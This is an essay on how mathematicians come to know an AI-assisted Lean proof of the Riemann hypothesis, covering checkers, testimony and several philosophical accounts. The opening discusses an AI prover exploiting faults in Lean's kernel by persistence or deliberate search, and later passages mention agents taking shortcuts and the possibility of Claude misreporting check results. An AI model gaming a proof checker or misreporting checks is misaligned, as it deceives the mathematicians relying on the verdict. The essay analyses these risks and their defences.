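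The checker can stay exactly the same while f rises in this way. Suppose that a single false attempt has a one in a million chance of hitting a fault, and that an AI system makes 10,000 different attempts at each false claim and submits any that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. The system doesn't need any plan to deceive. It only has to keep trying and use the checker's verdict to decide when to stop, which is how AI systems normally write Lean. In practice the danger from blind persistence is probably smaller than this, because honest mistakes rarely have the peculiar form that a fault requires. A system that read the kernel's code and searched for a fault deliberately could have a much better chance on each attempt than one in a million.

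AI systems can find such faults when people ask them to, as they did in the summer of 2026. Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean without an explicit request. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. His observation deserves some weight because he works on Lean and follows these incidents closely. But AI agents have taken other shortcuts in Lean, such as relying on a convenient definition, and one person's experience up to December 2026 is weak evidence about later models.

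People can reduce the danger by reserving one checker until the search is over. If the AI system gets feedback only from Lean's kernel, a separate checker such as nanoda will reject most proofs that exploit a fault in the kernel, unless that checker has the same fault. In the Fermat project, Anthropic ran nanoda only after the agents had finished.

This makes the AI system partly relevant again to how people know the theorem. If Burge is right, a mathematician who has never thought about provers that seek out faults may not need a view about them. Once she has a serious reason to worry, though, she has to answer the worry before relying on the check. If she answers it by citing Breitner's experience, or the record of the model that wrote the proof, her warrant is empirical. If she understands the proof that con-leche's algorithm is correct, she can rule out a fault in the algorithm by reasoning,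 but a prover could still search for one in the compiler or the software con-leche needs to run.

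## What the acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis proof rested on

The Riemann zeta function has a value ζ(s) for every complex number s except 1. (A complex number has the form x + yi, and x is its real part.) When the real part of s is greater than 1, the value is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and only one differentiable function extends this sum to the rest of the complex plane. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

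The zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, an error of about 130. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than √x · log x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over this error.

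### A proof that its discoverer hadn't mastered

Maier also points out that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Mathematicians therefore had good reason not to accept the proof on Levent Alpöge's word alone on 20 November 2026, and he didn't ask them to accept it that way.

In his announcement, Alpöge wrote that he had found the right setting for the argument but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A written version came to more than 250,000 pages. He thought it wrong to post something so unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. He also admitted that he has little mastery of one of the main subjects the proof uses, and that his summary of the parts Claude knew best might make no sense.

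So even Alpöge hadn't followed the whole argument, and his grounds for believing the theorem must have come largely from Lean. Appel and Haken were in a better position in 1976, since they could explain everything in their proof except the details of the calculation.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI system. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them. In slightly different words, they are:

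- Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by answering each of these.

### One line of Mathlib

The formal statement was already in Mathlib and is one line long. In words, any complex number where ζ is zero has real part 1/2, unless it is 1 or a negative even number. According to the certification, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.

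The clause about 1 came from that vetting. Loeffler and Stoll recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that Loeffler's first version left it out. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere. Nobody had chosen the value at 1, which resulted from an earlier step where Lean treats 1/0 as 0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement would be false. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the first version was correct.

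Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statement by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false because ζ(−2) = 0. Removing the clause about 1 makes no difference, and Lean can prove this.

A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, but she doesn't have to follow its complicated construction using integrals. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the sum above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so if those proofs are correct, the definition is too.

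Mathlib's statement is also older than the proof, so Claude couldn't have adjusted it to make the theorem easier. This is an advantage over Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, where many of the definitions came from an AI-generated library.

Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and three express the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is about relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. The statements of these four are in the release, not in Mathlib, and the communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who wants to accept all five theorems has to read about twenty lines. The exact wording matters because, for example, some L-functions have zeros with real part 0, so the statements would be false if they used "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0".

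### Dozens of computers and several checkers

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was among the first to compile the code. He records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files had compiled without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the proof that a checker can read without running any of Alpöge's code. A random error on one computer, or tampering with one copy, would almost certainly have produced a different export file. But a fault in Lean itself could have affected every copy in the same way.

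The code could compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis, because a symbol somewhere in its 17 million lines could have been given a new meaning, so that a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` was about something else. Members of the community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, showed that this statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build matched the official copies byte for byte.

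A fault in Lean's kernel was still possible, and that summer's soundness bugs gave mathematicians reason to take the possibility seriously. By the evening of 20 November, Lean's kernel had rechecked every file on Sutherland's machine, and the checkers con-leche, lean4lean and nanoda had accepted the proof, nanoda in just under 28 minutes. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that checkers written in C# and Java also accepted it. The certification gives special weight to con-leche and con-ron, because both come with proofs that their algorithm can't accept a false proof if set theory is consistent.

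The certification doesn't mention that these checks all involved Claude. Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Claude had misreported a result, one person might not have noticed. But Rubinstein published his scripts, Sutherland published his logs, and many other people ran the same programs. Chris Bailey's nanoda doesn't depend on con-leche, either. A mistake by Claude is therefore very unlikely to explain the agreement among the checks.

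On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a shorter proof with colleagues and Claude. It provides a further test of whether Alpöge's code depended by accident on an unknown fault in Lean. If the code did, that dependence would have had to survive a rewriting that removed more than 99% of the lines. This is good evidence against such a dependence, though weaker than a separately discovered proof, because the rewriting follows the original and could have kept a faulty step that Lean accepted. The two versions also use different editions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying he hasn't formally checked that the definitions in them are equivalent.

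### Reasoning, testimony, repeated trial and track record

The evidence falls into four kinds. People can follow an argument or reflect on a definition themselves (reasoning), take somebody's word (testimony), check whether several runs agree (repeated trial), or rely on how well something has worked before (track record).

| Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|
| Experts judged that Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Reasoning for the experts, testimony for everyone else |
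| Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file | Repeated trial |
| Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement | Repeated trial |
| Several checkers accepted the proof | Repeated trial |
| Con-leche and con-ron have proofs of correctness | Reasoning for anyone who follows those proofs, otherwise testimony that a kernel has accepted them |
| Lean and its checkers have worked well on other proofs | Track record |

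The table classifies what people learn when several runs agree. It leaves open how to classify a single run, which is a piece of reasoning according to Burge (1998) and more like an experiment according to Tymoczko.

Someone who only reads the certification must take everything in it on testimony except the statement of the theorem, which she can look up and judge for herself. The certification doesn't cite Lean's track record, but most readers probably rely on that record, because they have no other reason to think that a proof is likely to be correct if the kernel accepts it.

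### Applying the three philosophical accounts

The conclusions in this part come from applying the views of Tymoczko (who died in 1996), Burge, and Duede and Davey to the Riemann proof. None of them stated these conclusions themselves.

Tymoczko would probably find this a clearer case of empirical knowledge than the four colour theorem. In 1976 people could read the argument that reduced the theorem to a calculation. On the day of Alpöge's release, they could read the statement and the checkers' verdicts, but nobody had surveyed the proof itself. He could add that the communities defended the proof much as a laboratory defends a measurement, by having other people repeat it with other instruments.

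One of Tymoczko's complaints about the four colour theorem was that no mathematician had seen a proof of it. That does not apply here, because anyone can download and open Alpöge's files. But people know that the 17 million lines in those files are a proof, and not just something that looks like one, because programs accepted them. On Tymoczko's view, their knowledge that the Riemann hypothesis is true is therefore empirical.

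On Burge's 1998 view, a person who understands what a checker does may accept its output without a premise about its reliability, unless she has a stronger reason for doubt. The long history of false announcements is mainly a reason not to take Alpöge's word, and nobody had to take it. The soundness bugs of the summer are more serious because they cast doubt on the checkers. She can answer this doubt empirically, by noting that many checkers agreed, or largely by reasoning, if she understands con-leche's proof of correctness. By Burge's later reasoning, her knowledge would be slightly empirical even in the second case.

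Duede and Davey imagined a very similar case, in which a language model stores an unreadably long formal proof on a hard drive. They would say that Claude's opacity doesn't matter here, and that a mathematician who understands a transparent checker and runs it on the proof knows the Riemann hypothesis a priori. They would not say this of people who find the checker as mysterious as Claude.

So the three accounts disagree mainly about a fairly small group of people, who understand a checker and have run it.

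### Three people who accept the theorem

Sutherland belongs to this group if he understands one of the checkers he ran. He can also judge the statement, since he is a number theorist. He still relies on other people for some things, such as con-leche's proof of correctness if he hasn't worked through it, but he doesn't need anyone to tell him that the proof passed.

A number theorist who has read only the certification can read the line in Mathlib and understand exactly what it claims about ζ. She believes the claim because the Lean and Mathlib communities vouch for it, along with the two organisations that endorsed their statement. This testimony is strong because they explained what they had done and others could repeat it. On Burge's later view, her knowledge is empirical, and Tymoczko would agree.

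She could check the proof herself fairly easily. According to Jay, the original took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, but the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. After compiling it, she would no longer have to rely on the communities to know that it compiles. She would still need some reason to trust the checker, unless Burge's 1998 view is right and she understands how the checker works.

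A newspaper reader is much further from the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Guardian's summary, "Experts say the claim checks out". If she trusts the Guardian, she can learn from this that a famous conjecture is true. But if she has never heard of the zeta function, she doesn't know that its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, because she can't entertain that thought. She knows only that whatever mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis is true. Her knowledge is about what mathematicians have established, and it is empirical on any of the three accounts. Even on Burge's 1993 view, people can learn a theorem a priori from someone else only if they understand what they are told.

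### A 940-page draft

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

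These reports don't establish that the draft is beyond repair, and AI models can be wrong about errors too. But a reported error is often easy to check. A mathematician who reads the step and sees that it doesn't follow knows this by reasoning, and needn't trust the model that reported it. If she only counts how many models reported an error, she is relying on their track record.

An expert could read through Masullo's draft in a reasonable time, so it is surveyable in a sense that Alpöge's code isn't. Yet by 21 November the code gave people far better grounds for believing the theorem than the draft did. A readable proof supports a theorem only once somebody has read it carefully enough. As Dag Prawitz thought, a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

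### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted three results that Alpöge and others announced that day. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them in decreasing order of how "digested" they were:

- A proof that the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time came with a paper that people can read.
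- A proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations came with a paper whose strategy is broadly clear but which still needed proper writing.
- The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis came only in Lean.

All three have Lean versions, so the order has little to do with how certain they are. Tao expected people to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, but thought being able to talk to Alpöge would help.

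Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that when the proof was certified, mathematicians could publicly explain their grounds for accepting the theorem, but not why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else they might lead. They call the first of these knowledge and the rest understanding. Klowden and Tao had made the related point in March that a good proof usually shows readers which parts matter most. This also makes readers more confident, because they can see how to repair a small error. The kernel's verdict gives them more certainty than such an account could, but it doesn't show them which parts matter most.

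Understanding a proof is different from knowing its theorem a priori. Someone who spent sixteen years reading Alpöge's code line by line, and saw that each line followed, might know the theorem a priori with no idea of the proof's strategy. A number theorist who grasps the strategy but relies on Lean for the hardest estimate understands the proof better, although on Tymoczko's view her knowledge is empirical.

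In February 2026, nine months before the release, Weatherall and Wolfson, two professors at the University of California, Irvine, went further. Their paper, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argues that being correct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if somebody could turn it into a formal one, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles proofs play in mathematics. They deliberately don't focus on justification.

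Kempe's attempted proof of the four colour theorem shows that a proof can be valuable without being correct, since Appel and Haken's proof still relies on his method of swapping colours. Critics of formal proof often cite a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav to show that correctness isn't sufficient either. Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement is true, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematics because people invent new concepts and methods while they look for proofs. For the first few days, Alpöge's release was rather like an answer from this oracle, except that it came with a certificate.

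Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that producing correct proofs isn't in itself a contribution to mathematics. This seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis is true, including Schoenfeld's limit on the error in estimating how many primes there are below a given number. Once they knew the hypothesis was true, they could drop that condition from all of these theorems, even though nobody yet understood the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson could fairly reply that this value comes from the theorem and not from the proof. But then their argument is about what else mathematicians want from a proof, and it doesn't count against the claim that people know that the theorem is true.

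### From the code back to an argument

People soon began to extract the strategy. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an early map of the proof. Simplified a good deal, it describes the following argument:

1. Suppose that ζ has a zero with real part greater than 1/2.
2. This zero would force a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x to grow well beyond √x somewhere between Y and Y^1.5, if Y is large enough.
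3. However, there are arbitrarily large values of Y for which the sum stays below roughly √x throughout that range.
4. So no zero has real part greater than 1/2.
5. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, such as 0.3 and 0.7. So no nontrivial zero has real part less than 1/2 either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the sum stays small. A number theorist who follows the rest of the argument knows a priori that this estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis. She relies on the machine only for the estimate, much as readers of Appel and Haken relied on a computer only for the configurations. Jay reports an analysis with a similar result, in which the final argument uses 6.6% of the original code and the rest builds the tools for it.

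A prose explanation can also differ from the code, as the mismatch between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs shows. Readers of a guide such as Rubinstein's therefore can't assume that Lean has checked its steps and have to check them themselves.

Sernau's team also released a longer version of the new proof for human readers, with about 300,000 lines of code and a good deal of explanation. According to Jay, only one of the original files contained any comments. Jay estimates that the 76,000-line version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics if it had the same ratio of lines to pages as Alpöge's unreadable document. The true figure may well be higher, since compact code fits more into each line. But the work that filled the last known gap in the classification of finite simple groups is about 1,300 pages long, and people wrote and read it without a proof assistant. Specialists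 who worked through a text of that length would know the Riemann hypothesis in the way mathematicians have traditionally known theorems.
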